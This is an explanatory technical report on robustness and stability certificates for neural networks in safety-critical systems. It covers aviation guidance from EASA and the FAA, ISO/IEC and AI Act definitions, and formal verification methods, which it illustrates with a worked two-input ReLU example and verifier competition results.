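# Global Robustness and Stability as Certification Targets for Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems

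## What a robustness certificate is meant to show

A neural network is a mathematical function whose numerical settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. Engineers want to use such networks in aircraft, cars and medical devices, often for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as recognising objects in a camera image. But a very small change to the input can completely change a trained network's output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard-camera picture in which turning a single pixel green changes a network's reading of a traffic light from red to green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial but add that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs.

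A robustness certificate addresses this weakness. It is a proof, or a statistical statement with a stated error rate, that input changes of a specified kind and size leave a network's output the same or nearly the same. Authorities that approve safety-critical products have begun to ask for such evidence. Most of the guidance discussed below comes from civil aviation.

### Networks, disturbances and distances

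A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases.

A classifier turns its final scores into one of a fixed set of labels, either by picking the label with the highest score or by comparing one score with a threshold. It is robust if the label stays the same. A regression network outputs a quantity, such as a distance or an altitude, and is robust if that quantity changes by no more than a stated tolerance.

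A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand, and the calculations throughout use this one. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1 and might be the scaled readings of two sensors. Its output is

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the same first layer in a larger worked example. Neither input is negative, so the first ReLU returns x1 + x2. The second returns x1 − x2 when x1 is the larger input and zero otherwise. The output is therefore 2·x1 when x1 is at least x2 and x1 + x2 otherwise, or f = max(x1 + x2, 2·x1). The network classifies an input as "alarm" when the output exceeds a threshold of 1.3 and as "no alarm" otherwise. At the input (0.8, 0.2), the two ReLUs return 1.0 and 0.6, so the output is 1.6 and the class is "alarm", with a margin of 0.3 above the threshold.

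A perturbation is any change to the input, whether from sensor noise, dirt on a lens or a deliberate attack. A norm is a rule for measuring its size. Suppose the readings shift from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.25), a change of −0.1 in one input and +0.05 in the other. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, 0.1. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 0.15, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, about 0.11. The output after the shift is 1.4, so the alarm still sounds.

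A norm and a maximum size ε, called the radius, define the perturbation set, which contains all the changes a certificate covers. The choice of norm matters in practice. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 0.01 allows every pixel to change at once, but none by more than 0.01. The green pixel in the traffic-light picture is a large change to one pixel, so it falls outside that set, and a network with a valid certificate for the set could still misread the light.

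### Proving a property and approving a product

Shifting the input to (0.7, 0.25) tests only one of infinitely many perturbed inputs. Here, verification means proving that a property holds for all of them, though aviation engineers also use the word for tests and reviews. Kwiatkowska and Zhang state the mathematical problem as proving that every input that satisfies a precondition produces an output that satisfies a postcondition. For robustness, the precondition is that the input lies in the perturbation set, and the postcondition is that the network gives it the right label.

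Programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers, and they differ in what they guarantee. The example network's output never exceeds 2, but a fast verifier may fail to prove this. If it bounds each ReLU separately, it finds that the first can reach 2 and the second can reach 1, so it can prove only that the output is at most 3 and returns "unknown". That bound is too loose because the two terms peak at different inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 0). This verifier is sound, since it never certifies a false property, but it is not complete, since it can fail to certify a true one.

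A complete verifier, given enough time, proves every true property or returns a counterexample. Here it could split the domain where x1 = x2. The output is 2·x1 on one side and x1 + x2 on the other, and neither can exceed 2. If the property were that the output never exceeds 1.9, the verifier would return an input such as (1, 0), where the output is 2. Each further ReLU that can be on or off within the domain may double the number of cases, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete verifier fails to prove some true properties. An unsound one is much worse for safety, because it puts false statements into the evidence.

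Certification is a legal act. Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic aviation law that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies, defines it as recognition, "based on an appropriate assessment", that a product, part, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. A proof about a network can be part of that assessment but cannot replace it. Computer scientists, however, routinely write of "certifying" a network when they have proved something about it without any authority taking part. From here on, this report uses "certificate" in the computer scientists' sense and calls approval by an authority "approval".

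*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts how researchers proved exact safety properties of a neural network built for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision-avoidance system. They used an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Their result holds for that network whether or not a regulator ever reviews it.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the second case, a small network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved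 an issue paper recording the agreement. The FAA uses issue papers to settle such novel questions. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly an insider's account. Collins also deliberately chose an easy case, a function that only advises pilots and has assurance level D, the second lowest of five. General rules are not yet final. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the comments on them in September 2026.

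### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit learned weights

Authorities would need less robustness evidence if they could assess a neural network the way they assess other software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers refine system requirements into detailed software requirements and write code to meet them. They keep records that link each requirement to its code and each piece of code to a requirement, so a reviewer can find out why any line is there. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their requirements-based tests execute. Code that no test reaches may indicate a missing requirement or an unintended function.

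Training a neural network breaks the traceability between requirements and code. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) states that "those links are broken" because the designer cannot derive detailed requirements that describe the learned network, and so cannot show that they cover the higher-level requirements. The lowest level of the design may be thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic. In a set of slides, Cofer (2023) calls traceability objectives "irrelevant" for machine learning, because no neuron, weight or line of code represents a design choice that can be traced to a particular requirement.

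Structural coverage fails for a different reason: it is too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can yield 100% coverage. If the example network's code computes each ReLU as a maximum, without branches, a single test at (0.8, 0.2) executes all of it. A network with the weights changed to compute just 2·x1 passes the same test, with the same output of 1.6 and full coverage. Yet at (0.5, 0.9) the original network outputs 1.4 and raises the alarm, while the changed network outputs 1.0 and does not.

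The networks at issue here are deterministic, because their weights stay fixed after training. The FAA classes such systems as "fixed and deterministic algorithms", and the example network returns 1.6 at (0.8, 0.2) every time. The statistical element lies in the step from data to weights, and so in how well the finished network meets its requirement on untested inputs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, which found that for machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". For these networks, the paper goes too far in concluding from this that the output itself is non-deterministic by design.

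The FAA expects conventional assurance methods to still work for the hardware and software that execute a network, although engineers can trace these only as far up as the network's definition. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), places the gap in tracing where general requirements give way to data. In perception, for instance, an engineer can write that the system must detect a runway, but the more detailed specification of what a runway looks like exists only in the labelled training images.

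Authorities therefore look for evidence about how the finished network behaves. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) states that existing development assurance methods "are not adapted" to learning. It keeps the requirements-based approach for the whole system and proposes adding to the existing methods a "learning assurance" process, whose objectives include robustness. Proof can supply only part of what such a process needs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of certification approaches, which concluded that no single method suffices at all levels of criticality and that formal verification, monitoring during operation and constraints on system design each meet only some of the objectives.

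### From certificate to safety

Several steps lie between a theorem about a network and the safety of an aircraft or a car, and the literature mostly treats them separately. The argument below is a reconstruction that joins these steps into one chain. It does not reproduce the wording of any standard.

1. The network has the robustness property across its domain.
2. The program that runs has the property too.
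3. The undisturbed outputs are right, and stable outputs keep the system safe.
4. The declared domain and perturbation set contain what the system will meet.

If all four hold, the disturbances the system meets in service will not turn a safe output into a dangerous one. Parts of the chain have clear precedents. In slides for the standards body RTCA, NASA (2024) sketches a safety argument based on component specifications and assumptions about the domain and environment. Agogino and colleagues distinguish the trained model from the executable version on board. They also separate two things an assessor must establish about a learned component: that it performs its intended function correctly, and that it does not contribute to a harmful failure of the aircraft.

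The example network shows how each premise could fail. The first premise needs careful wording. At (0.65, 0.2) the output is exactly 1.3, which raises no alarm, but any increase in x1 does. A rule that nearby inputs must always share a class would fail here, as it would for almost any useful classifier, so a workable global property has to make some exception for decision boundaries.

The second premise is in doubt because the calculations above use exact arithmetic and an onboard computer does not. Engineers may also prune or otherwise transform a trained network before installing it, and a proof about the original network is then about a different function from the one in use.

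The third premise matters because a robust output can still be wrong. Suppose the readings (0.8, 0.2) come from a harmless situation. The alarm is then false, and a certificate around that point guarantees that the network will keep raising it under every small disturbance. Even a correct alarm helps only if the rest of the system, including any human operator, can act on it in time.

As for the fourth, a faulty sensor might send x1 = −1 while x2 = 0.5. Both ReLUs then return zero, so the network outputs 0, but the formula max(x1 + x2, 2·x1) gives −0.5. A proof that relies on the formula is valid in the declared domain, where the formula and the network always agree, but this input lies outside that domain.

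The premises also need different kinds of evidence. A sound verifier can in principle settle the first. The fourth is a claim about weather, sensors, traffic and people, so no theorem about the network can establish it. A system may still be safe where a premise fails, perhaps because a pilot or an independent monitor catches the error, but its safety then depends on the pilot or monitor rather than the certificate. The rest of the text examines the four premises, starting with the property that standards and aviation rules require.

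## How standards and aviation rules define stability and robustness

EASA's non-binding 2024 guidance, usually known as Concept Paper Issue 2, covers systems that assist a human operator or work in a team with one. EASA presents it as a first set of objectives that applicants can use until formal rules exist. Most objectives have an "anticipated" means of compliance, which describes the evidence EASA expects to see. Objectives prefixed LM concern the trained model, which is the network as it stands when training ends. Those prefixed IMP concern the inference model, which is the version that engineers have converted into software or hardware for the aircraft.

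### What EASA asks applicants to show

Objective LM-11 calls for an analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm. The applicant has to examine whether training still produces a similar network when some data points change or carry wrong labels, or when the random starting weights differ. Suppose that one training set produces the example network, and a slightly different set produces the network that computes just 2·x1. At (0.5, 0.9) only the first raises the alarm, so the learning algorithm is unstable. Yet neither network is especially sensitive to its inputs, since changing each input by at most 0.05 changes the output of either network by at most 0.1.

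LM-12 concerns a single finished network whose inputs fluctuate in operation, for example from sensor noise. The applicant should verify the network's stability, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". The constituent is the part of the system that contains the network and its data processing, and its operational design domain (ODD) is the declared range of conditions in which it is meant to work. EASA expects verification cases for ordinary inputs, edge and corner cases at the extremes of the domain, and singular points, which in mathematics are places where a function stops being smooth.

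LM-13 calls for "robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". Its test cases again include singular points and edge or corner cases, with snow and fog as examples for computer vision. EASA adds out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from outside the declared domain or follow a different distribution from the data used to develop the network. It also adds "adversarial" cases, meaning any test that does not derive from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour. Researchers usually use the word more narrowly, for a small input change chosen to make a network err. EASA suggests that developers search for adversarial cases with optimisation tools, as an attacker would, and retrain the network on what they find.

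Edge and corner cases appear under both LM-12 and LM-13. Under LM-12, an engineer takes an input at the extreme of the domain, disturbs it slightly and checks whether the output changes. Under LM-13, the engineer checks whether the network works in the extreme condition itself. Fog can change almost every pixel by a large amount, so a perturbation set with a small radius does not contain it. A network that misses the runway in every foggy image, with or without sensor noise, is stable in fog but not robust to it.

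IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat LM-12 and LM-13 for the deployed model, in slightly weaker terms. IMP-09 does not specify the whole ODD, although the expected evidence must still cover all of it. IMP-10 keeps the edge, corner and OOD cases but does not mention adversarial ones. EASA may be relying on IMP-06, under which applicants should verify that conversion has not harmed the model's properties. Even so, engineers who search for adversarial inputs only on the trained model could miss those that fool only the deployed one.

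### A global property and local methods

LM-12 is a demand about every input in a domain. To write it as mathematics, let D be the set of inputs that the ODD allows, ε the largest disturbance and δ the largest acceptable change in the output. A network f is stable over D if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

Both x and x′ vary here, so the condition applies to every pair of nearby inputs in the domain. Researchers call this property global robustness, and "stability over the ODD" is another name for it. A local property fixes x and lets only x′ vary.

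In LM-12, EASA does not specify the norm, ε or δ in the formula, so the applicant has to choose and justify them. Noise can push a reading at the edge of the domain just outside it, and LM-12 does not specify whether the requirement still applies there. A global property of a classifier also needs an exception for decision boundaries, and LM-12 does not include one.

The example network, treated as a regression, outputs the larger of x1 + x2 and 2·x1. If each input changes by at most 0.05, each of these quantities changes by at most 0.1, and so does the larger of the two. The network is therefore stable over its whole domain for ε = 0.05 in the L∞ norm and δ = 0.1.

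Networks of practical size are much harder. Under LM-13, EASA calls formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, a promising means of compliance, but adds that in the current state of research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". This is hard to reconcile with LM-12, where EASA requires coverage of the whole domain but expects verification cases as evidence, and tests can only sample a domain. Proof could cover all of it, but EASA does not mention proof under LM-12. An applicant who followed the guidance exactly would therefore have no method that fully satisfies LM-12.

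One option is to cover the domain with many local proofs. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into hypercubes, boxes in many dimensions, to assess data density and model stability. The example network's domain divides into 25 squares of side 0.2. In each of 18 squares, every input has the same class, and a complete local verifier could prove it. The decision boundary runs through the other seven, so no proof of a constant class can succeed there. Smaller squares would reduce the uncertified area but not eliminate it.

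The number of boxes is a worse problem. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reads 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, at 25 moments during take-off. Dividing the range of each parameter into five gives about 6.1 billion boxes, even ignoring how the parameters change from one moment to the next. The network receives 350 numbers, and dividing the range of each into five gives a number of boxes with 245 digits.

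*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* also reads LM-12 and IMP-09 as requiring coverage of the whole ODD. It proposes running the network at every point of a discretised ODD and recording every deviation from the correct answer. This is exhaustive if the system rounds every incoming reading to one of those points; otherwise, the inputs between them remain untested. The ODD must also have few enough dimensions for the sweep to finish.

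Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wrote a stability requirement for their estimator. For every possible input, adding ε, the smallest step that the computer's number format can represent, to all 350 numbers must change the estimate by less than 0.001. This is a global property because it covers the whole domain and compares two runs of one network.

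The "stability" requirement is narrow, however, because it shifts all the inputs together in the same direction. The function 100·(x1 − x2) would pass with no change in output, yet its output moves by 200ε if one input rises by ε and the other falls by ε. The requirement may be enough to limit the effect of rounding errors, which is its purpose, but the sensor noise that EASA has in mind under LM-12 does not shift all readings together. The separate "robustness" requirement is even further from LM-13, since it requires values computed inside the network to stay within specified ranges to prevent numerical overflow. Both requirements come from a team that set out to follow EASA's guidance, so an assessor cannot infer from the words "stability" and "robustness" alone what the engineers have verified.

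### From concept paper to regulation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposed rule, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. In the terms of reference for this rulemaking task, RMT.0742, EASA lists related regulations on subjects from aircrew to aerodromes and expects to amend all related certification specifications.

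*Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, quotes EASA and several aviation organisations on what the proposal contains. The proposal keeps learning assurance, including the verification of performance and robustness, and adds continuous monitoring in service. Assurance would still become stricter as a system gains authority or affects safety more. The largest change is that optional guidance would become a regulatory framework for all of aviation. The regulatory team at the training company CAE describes the requirements as high-level and technology-neutral, which suggests that much of the technical detail will have to come from industry standards.

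EASA told Halldale that the proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system may be, so the early cases would exclude those where a wrong output is most dangerous. The proposal would also forbid safety-related systems from learning in operation. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each update through a controlled change process. A certificate applies only to the weights that the verifier examined, so it would be of little use for a system that kept learning.

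The first proposal is not yet final. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice was due in 2026, and EASA told Halldale that it would connect the general framework to the existing aviation regulations. EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI in a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors. The list includes NPA 2025-07 but no second notice, so EASA had probably not published it by then. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of agency slides by Waller, shows the rulemaking as part of a phase that runs until 2027.

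On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says this version extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a human may be absent during the operation, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning. The stability objectives remain, with new numbers. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, match LM-12 to a new objective, SU-LM-12. They match both LM-11 and an older objective on the reproducibility of training to SU-LM-05, so EASA appears to have merged those two.

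Christensen and colleagues also describe a problem that arises before any proof. For complex systems, experts often cannot write down the ODD in advance because they do not know how its parameters depend on one another. Christensen and colleagues propose constructing the ODD from recorded data instead. They say this method can help engineers choose verification cases for LM-12 but only partly supports the objective, because it never evaluates the network's output under perturbations. The method also makes the meaning of "the whole ODD" depend on which data were recorded.

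### The ISO/IEC definitions

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3 covers statistical methods and was still a draft for comment in December 2025. That draft defines stability as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input" (ISO/IEC, 2025).

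Whether the example network meets this definition depends on whether its output is taken to be the number it computes or the resulting alarm decision. When the readings shift from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.25), the number falls from 1.6 to 1.4, but the alarm still sounds. Taken literally, the definition requires an unchanged output, so it suits classifiers but excludes almost every regression network. A later passage in the draft lets developers specify whether the output must stay the same or may vary within a limit. The definition also doesn't specify whether the condition applies at one input or at all of them, so it can describe either local or global robustness.

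ISO/IEC defines robustness more broadly, as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". Performance is measured over many inputs, so it can stay the same while individual outputs change. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and a little noise corrects 20 of its errors but introduces 20 new ones. Its accuracy is still 95%, so by this measure it is robust to the noise, even though 40 of its outputs have changed and the 20 new errors might be serious in a landing aid.

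The draft divides robustness into two kinds. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain, such as background noise for a system that recognises German as spoken in Germany. OOD robustness concerns conditions outside that domain, such as Austrian German, and also familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. For example, if the developers assumed equal numbers of male and female speakers but 80% of the actual users are men, overall performance may differ from the test results, even though the system was built for both male and female voices. EASA's LM-13 does not separate the two kinds, since it puts in-domain fog and OOD inputs under the same heading.

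ISO/IEC and EASA largely agree on methods. According to the draft, formal methods can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under "locally varying conditions", as Part 2 illustrates. Statistical methods complement them by exploring an input space too large to search exhaustively. A formal proof covers every input in a small region and a statistical assessment samples a large one, so neither amounts to a proof over the whole domain.

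EASA knew early on that the vocabularies differed. The slides for its *MLEAP Project* (2023), which researched the approval of machine learning, include a task to align the definitions in EASA's concept paper, its joint reports with Daedalean and ISO/IEC 24029. Later texts still use the words differently.

### ED-324, the AI Act and road vehicles

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing an industry standard that should fill in much of the detail for aviation. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EASA has said it will complete its own means of compliance partly on the basis of this work. The standard was not yet final in 2026, when Valot and colleagues described it as "on-going".

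Valot and colleagues describe development under ED-324 as a W, made of two consecutive V-shaped cycles. The first runs from requirements and data to a trained model, and the second from the trained model to verified software. The requirements for the machine-learning constituent include a description of the operational design domain (ODD) and requirements for performance, stability and robustness. ED-324 also defines generalisation, which means that the constituent meets its performance requirements on data not used in training or testing. Valot and colleagues extend this definition to all requirements, so stability must hold for any data in the ODD, which again makes it a global property. They found it unclear how these requirements should connect to the high-level software requirements of DO-178C, and they propose treating the two as identical.

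The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is much more general. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The article covers adversarial examples and data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data) under cybersecurity. It sets no perturbation size and does not require proof. Either a local certificate or a good set of tests could support a claim of compliance.

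The AI Act's high-risk rules have been delayed. The Council of the EU gave their original starting dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The consultancy IntuitionLabs, citing the European Commission's AI Act service desk, now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Article 15. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step toward such rules.

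For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) starts from hazards that arise without any component failing, because a function's specification or performance falls short. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, including those that nobody has yet identified. The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour, such as low sun that makes a network miss a pedestrian. Under this approach, a network's output is a concern only if it can contribute to harm, whether or not it is stable.

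### Stability in control theory, and a table of terms

Control engineers use "stability" in yet another sense. They call a system stable if it stays near a desired state, or returns to it, after a disturbance. This is a property of the whole loop, in which the controller's output changes the aircraft's state and the new state becomes the controller's next input.

Suppose s is an aircraft's deviation from its intended altitude, and at each step the controller adds a correction u, so that the next deviation is s + u. A network that computes u = 0.1·s is very stable in the standards' sense, since an input change of 0.01 changes its output by only 0.001. But the correction has the wrong sign, so the deviation grows by 10% at every step and is more than 100 times as large after 50 steps. A network that computes u = −0.9·s is nine times as sensitive to its input, yet it cuts the deviation to a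 tenth at every step. A certificate of robustness therefore does not establish that a control loop is stable. The machine-learning handbook of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, ECSS (2024), has separate illustrations for robustness to input variation and for the robustness of a closed loop driven by a neural network.

The table matches the terms in these documents to the ones that researchers use.

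| Term and where it appears | What varies | What has to hold | Researchers' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm (EASA, LM-11) | Training data, random starting weights, training settings | Training yields a similar network | Algorithmic stability |
| Stability of the model in one verification case (EASA, LM-12 and IMP-09) | Small disturbances of one input | The output stays the same or within a tolerance | Local robustness, if a proof covers all the disturbances |
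| Stability over the whole ODD (EASA, LM-12 and IMP-09) | Both the input and its disturbance | The same, for every pair of nearby inputs | Global robustness |
| Numerical stability of inference (Valot and colleagues) | One tiny shift common to all inputs, at every point of the domain | The estimate changes by less than 0.001 | A restricted form of global robustness |
| Robustness in adverse conditions (EASA, LM-13 and IMP-10) | Fog, snow, extremes of the domain, OOD inputs; adversarial inputs under LM-13 only | Behaviour remains acceptable | Robustness to corruption and distribution shift; adversarial robustness |
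| Stability (ISO/IEC draft) | Specified input perturbations | The output is invariant | Local or global robustness, depending on which inputs the claim covers |
| Robustness (ISO/IEC draft) | Any circumstances, in or out of the domain | The level of performance | Robust accuracy; OOD generalisation |
| Robustness (AI Act, Article 15) | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | The system is as resilient as possible | Fault tolerance, with no single formal equivalent |
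| Stability (control theory) | The state of the whole control loop | The state stays near its target or returns to it | Closed-loop or Lyapunov stability |

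## Local robustness: a guarantee around one input

Local robustness is the property that most neural network verifiers try to prove. For a classifier f, an input x and a radius ε, it requires that

class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

For a regression network, the condition becomes |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance.

Researchers differ on which class the network must output for inputs near x. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) uses the definition above, which only requires the prediction to stay the same as at x. Kwiatkowska and Zhang require the correct label throughout. A network that misclassifies a sign in the same way under every small disturbance is robust at that input by the first definition but not by the second.

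*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a set of slides on networks that stand in for other models, uses a more flexible condition for regression. Engineers set a lower and an upper limit around the output f(x), and the two limits can lie at different distances from it. The verifier computes the furthest that any output can stray beyond either limit when the input changes by up to 5%, and the property holds if no output strays beyond them. Unequal distances suit a quantity such as the remaining life of a component, where an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate.

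Engineers can also search for the largest ε for which the guarantee holds, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius. Near (0.8, 0.2) the example network outputs 2·x1, which falls to the threshold of 1.3 when x1 falls to 0.65. The alarm therefore stays on under any L∞ disturbance smaller than 0.15. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the solver Marabou to measure how far an input can move before the output becomes unstable in networks that detect faults aboard satellites.

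### Exact encodings

An exact method checks robustness by searching for a counterexample. For the example network at (0.8, 0.2) with ε = 0.1 in the L∞ norm, a counterexample would have x1 between 0.7 and 0.9, x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, and an output of at most 1.3. Each ReLU adds a choice between on and off to the search.

An SMT solver works through these choices and discards any that contradict the other constraints. Here x1 + x2 is at least 0.8 and x1 − x2 is at least 0.4, so both ReLUs must be on. The output is then 2·x1. A counterexample needs an output of at most 1.3, so x1 would have to be at most 0.65. But x1 is at least 0.7, so no counterexample exists and the network is robust at this input.

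Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice as arithmetic. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a),

where a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. An optimiser can then find the lowest output in the box, which is 1.4 here. The encoding needs values for l and u, and tight values make the search shorter, so even exact solvers usually begin with the faster methods described next.

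### Bound propagation

Bound propagation pushes the whole perturbation set through the network one layer at a time. The simplest version uses intervals. In the same box, the first ReLU receives a value between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second a value between 0.4 and 0.8, so the output is bounded between 1.2 and 2.0. The lower bound is below the threshold of 1.3, so the proof fails. The bound is loose because no single input minimizes both ReLUs: the first is lowest when x2 = 0.1 and the second when x2 = 0.3.

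A zonotope avoids this error by recording how each quantity depends on the inputs. It writes x1 as 0.8 + 0.1·e1 and x2 as 0.2 + 0.1·e2, where e1 and e2 range independently from −1 to 1. The two ReLUs then receive

1.0 + 0.1·e1 + 0.1·e2 and 0.6 + 0.1·e1 − 0.1·e2.

Both stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The e2 terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1.6 + 0.2·e1. The output therefore lies between 1.4 and 1.8, which is the exact range, and the alarm is certified.

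This precision disappears when a ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input can be positive or negative within the region. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through the same network over the whole unit square, where x1 − x2 runs from −1 to 1. A zonotope can only represent straight-line relationships, so it encloses the bent ReLU in a sloping band and adds a new variable, e3, for the position within the band. Their output is

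1.5 + 0.75·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.5·e3,

which ranges from 0 to 3. The true range is 0 to 2. Their band is wider than it needs to be, but the narrowest one with the same slope still gives an upper bound of 2.5. Enlarging the region makes more ReLUs unstable and widens the band around each of them, and in a deep network the errors feed into later layers. This is why a method that is exact around one input can be useless over a whole domain.

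Linear relaxation, the basis of the CROWN family of verifiers, lets the lower and upper edges of the band have different slopes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the lower edge as α·z, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1, so a verifier can search for the α that gives the best bound. At (0.8, 0.7) with ε = 0.1, the lower bound on the example network's output is 1.3 + 0.1·α, so the proof narrowly fails at α = 0 but succeeds for any larger value.

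### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation cannot prove some true properties, whichever slope is chosen. At (0.5, 0.5), the example network outputs 1.0 and raises no alarm. Disturbances of up to ε can raise the output to 1 + 2ε, so the class stays the same up to ε = 0.15. Intervals give an upper bound of 1 + 4ε, which certifies the class only up to ε = 0.075. Linear relaxation gives 1 + 3ε, which certifies it only up to ε = 0.1.

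For ε = 0.12, the relaxed bound is 1.36 and the proof fails. Branch and bound splits the problem on the unstable ReLU. If the ReLU is on, the output is 2·x1, and if it is off, the output is x1 + x2. In both cases the output is at most 1.24, which is below 1.3, so the property holds. In a larger network, the verifier bounds each branch and splits the ones it can't prove again. The method is complete because, given enough time, it can fix every ReLU as on or off, and each remaining branch is then a linear problem that it can solve exactly.

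A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes, but this is practical only when the network has few inputs. PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for large ones.

### How far verifiers scale

The best public evidence on scale comes from an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

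Much of this depends on splitting. SuperSimple, an entry that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation without splitting, proved 544 properties, just over a quarter of the winner's total.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver extended to handle ReLUs, and tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which each have 300 neurons and five inputs. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. These results concern single advisories, not the flight paths that follow from a series of them.

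The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on part of the 2026 competition.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace component life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
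| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG16, by far the largest network in the table, but some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the tool left 77 of their 200 problems unsettled. Difficulty also depends on how a network is written. For one benchmark, researchers rewrote networks to compute exactly the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The two leading tools still solved all 120 problems, while PyRAT solved 94.

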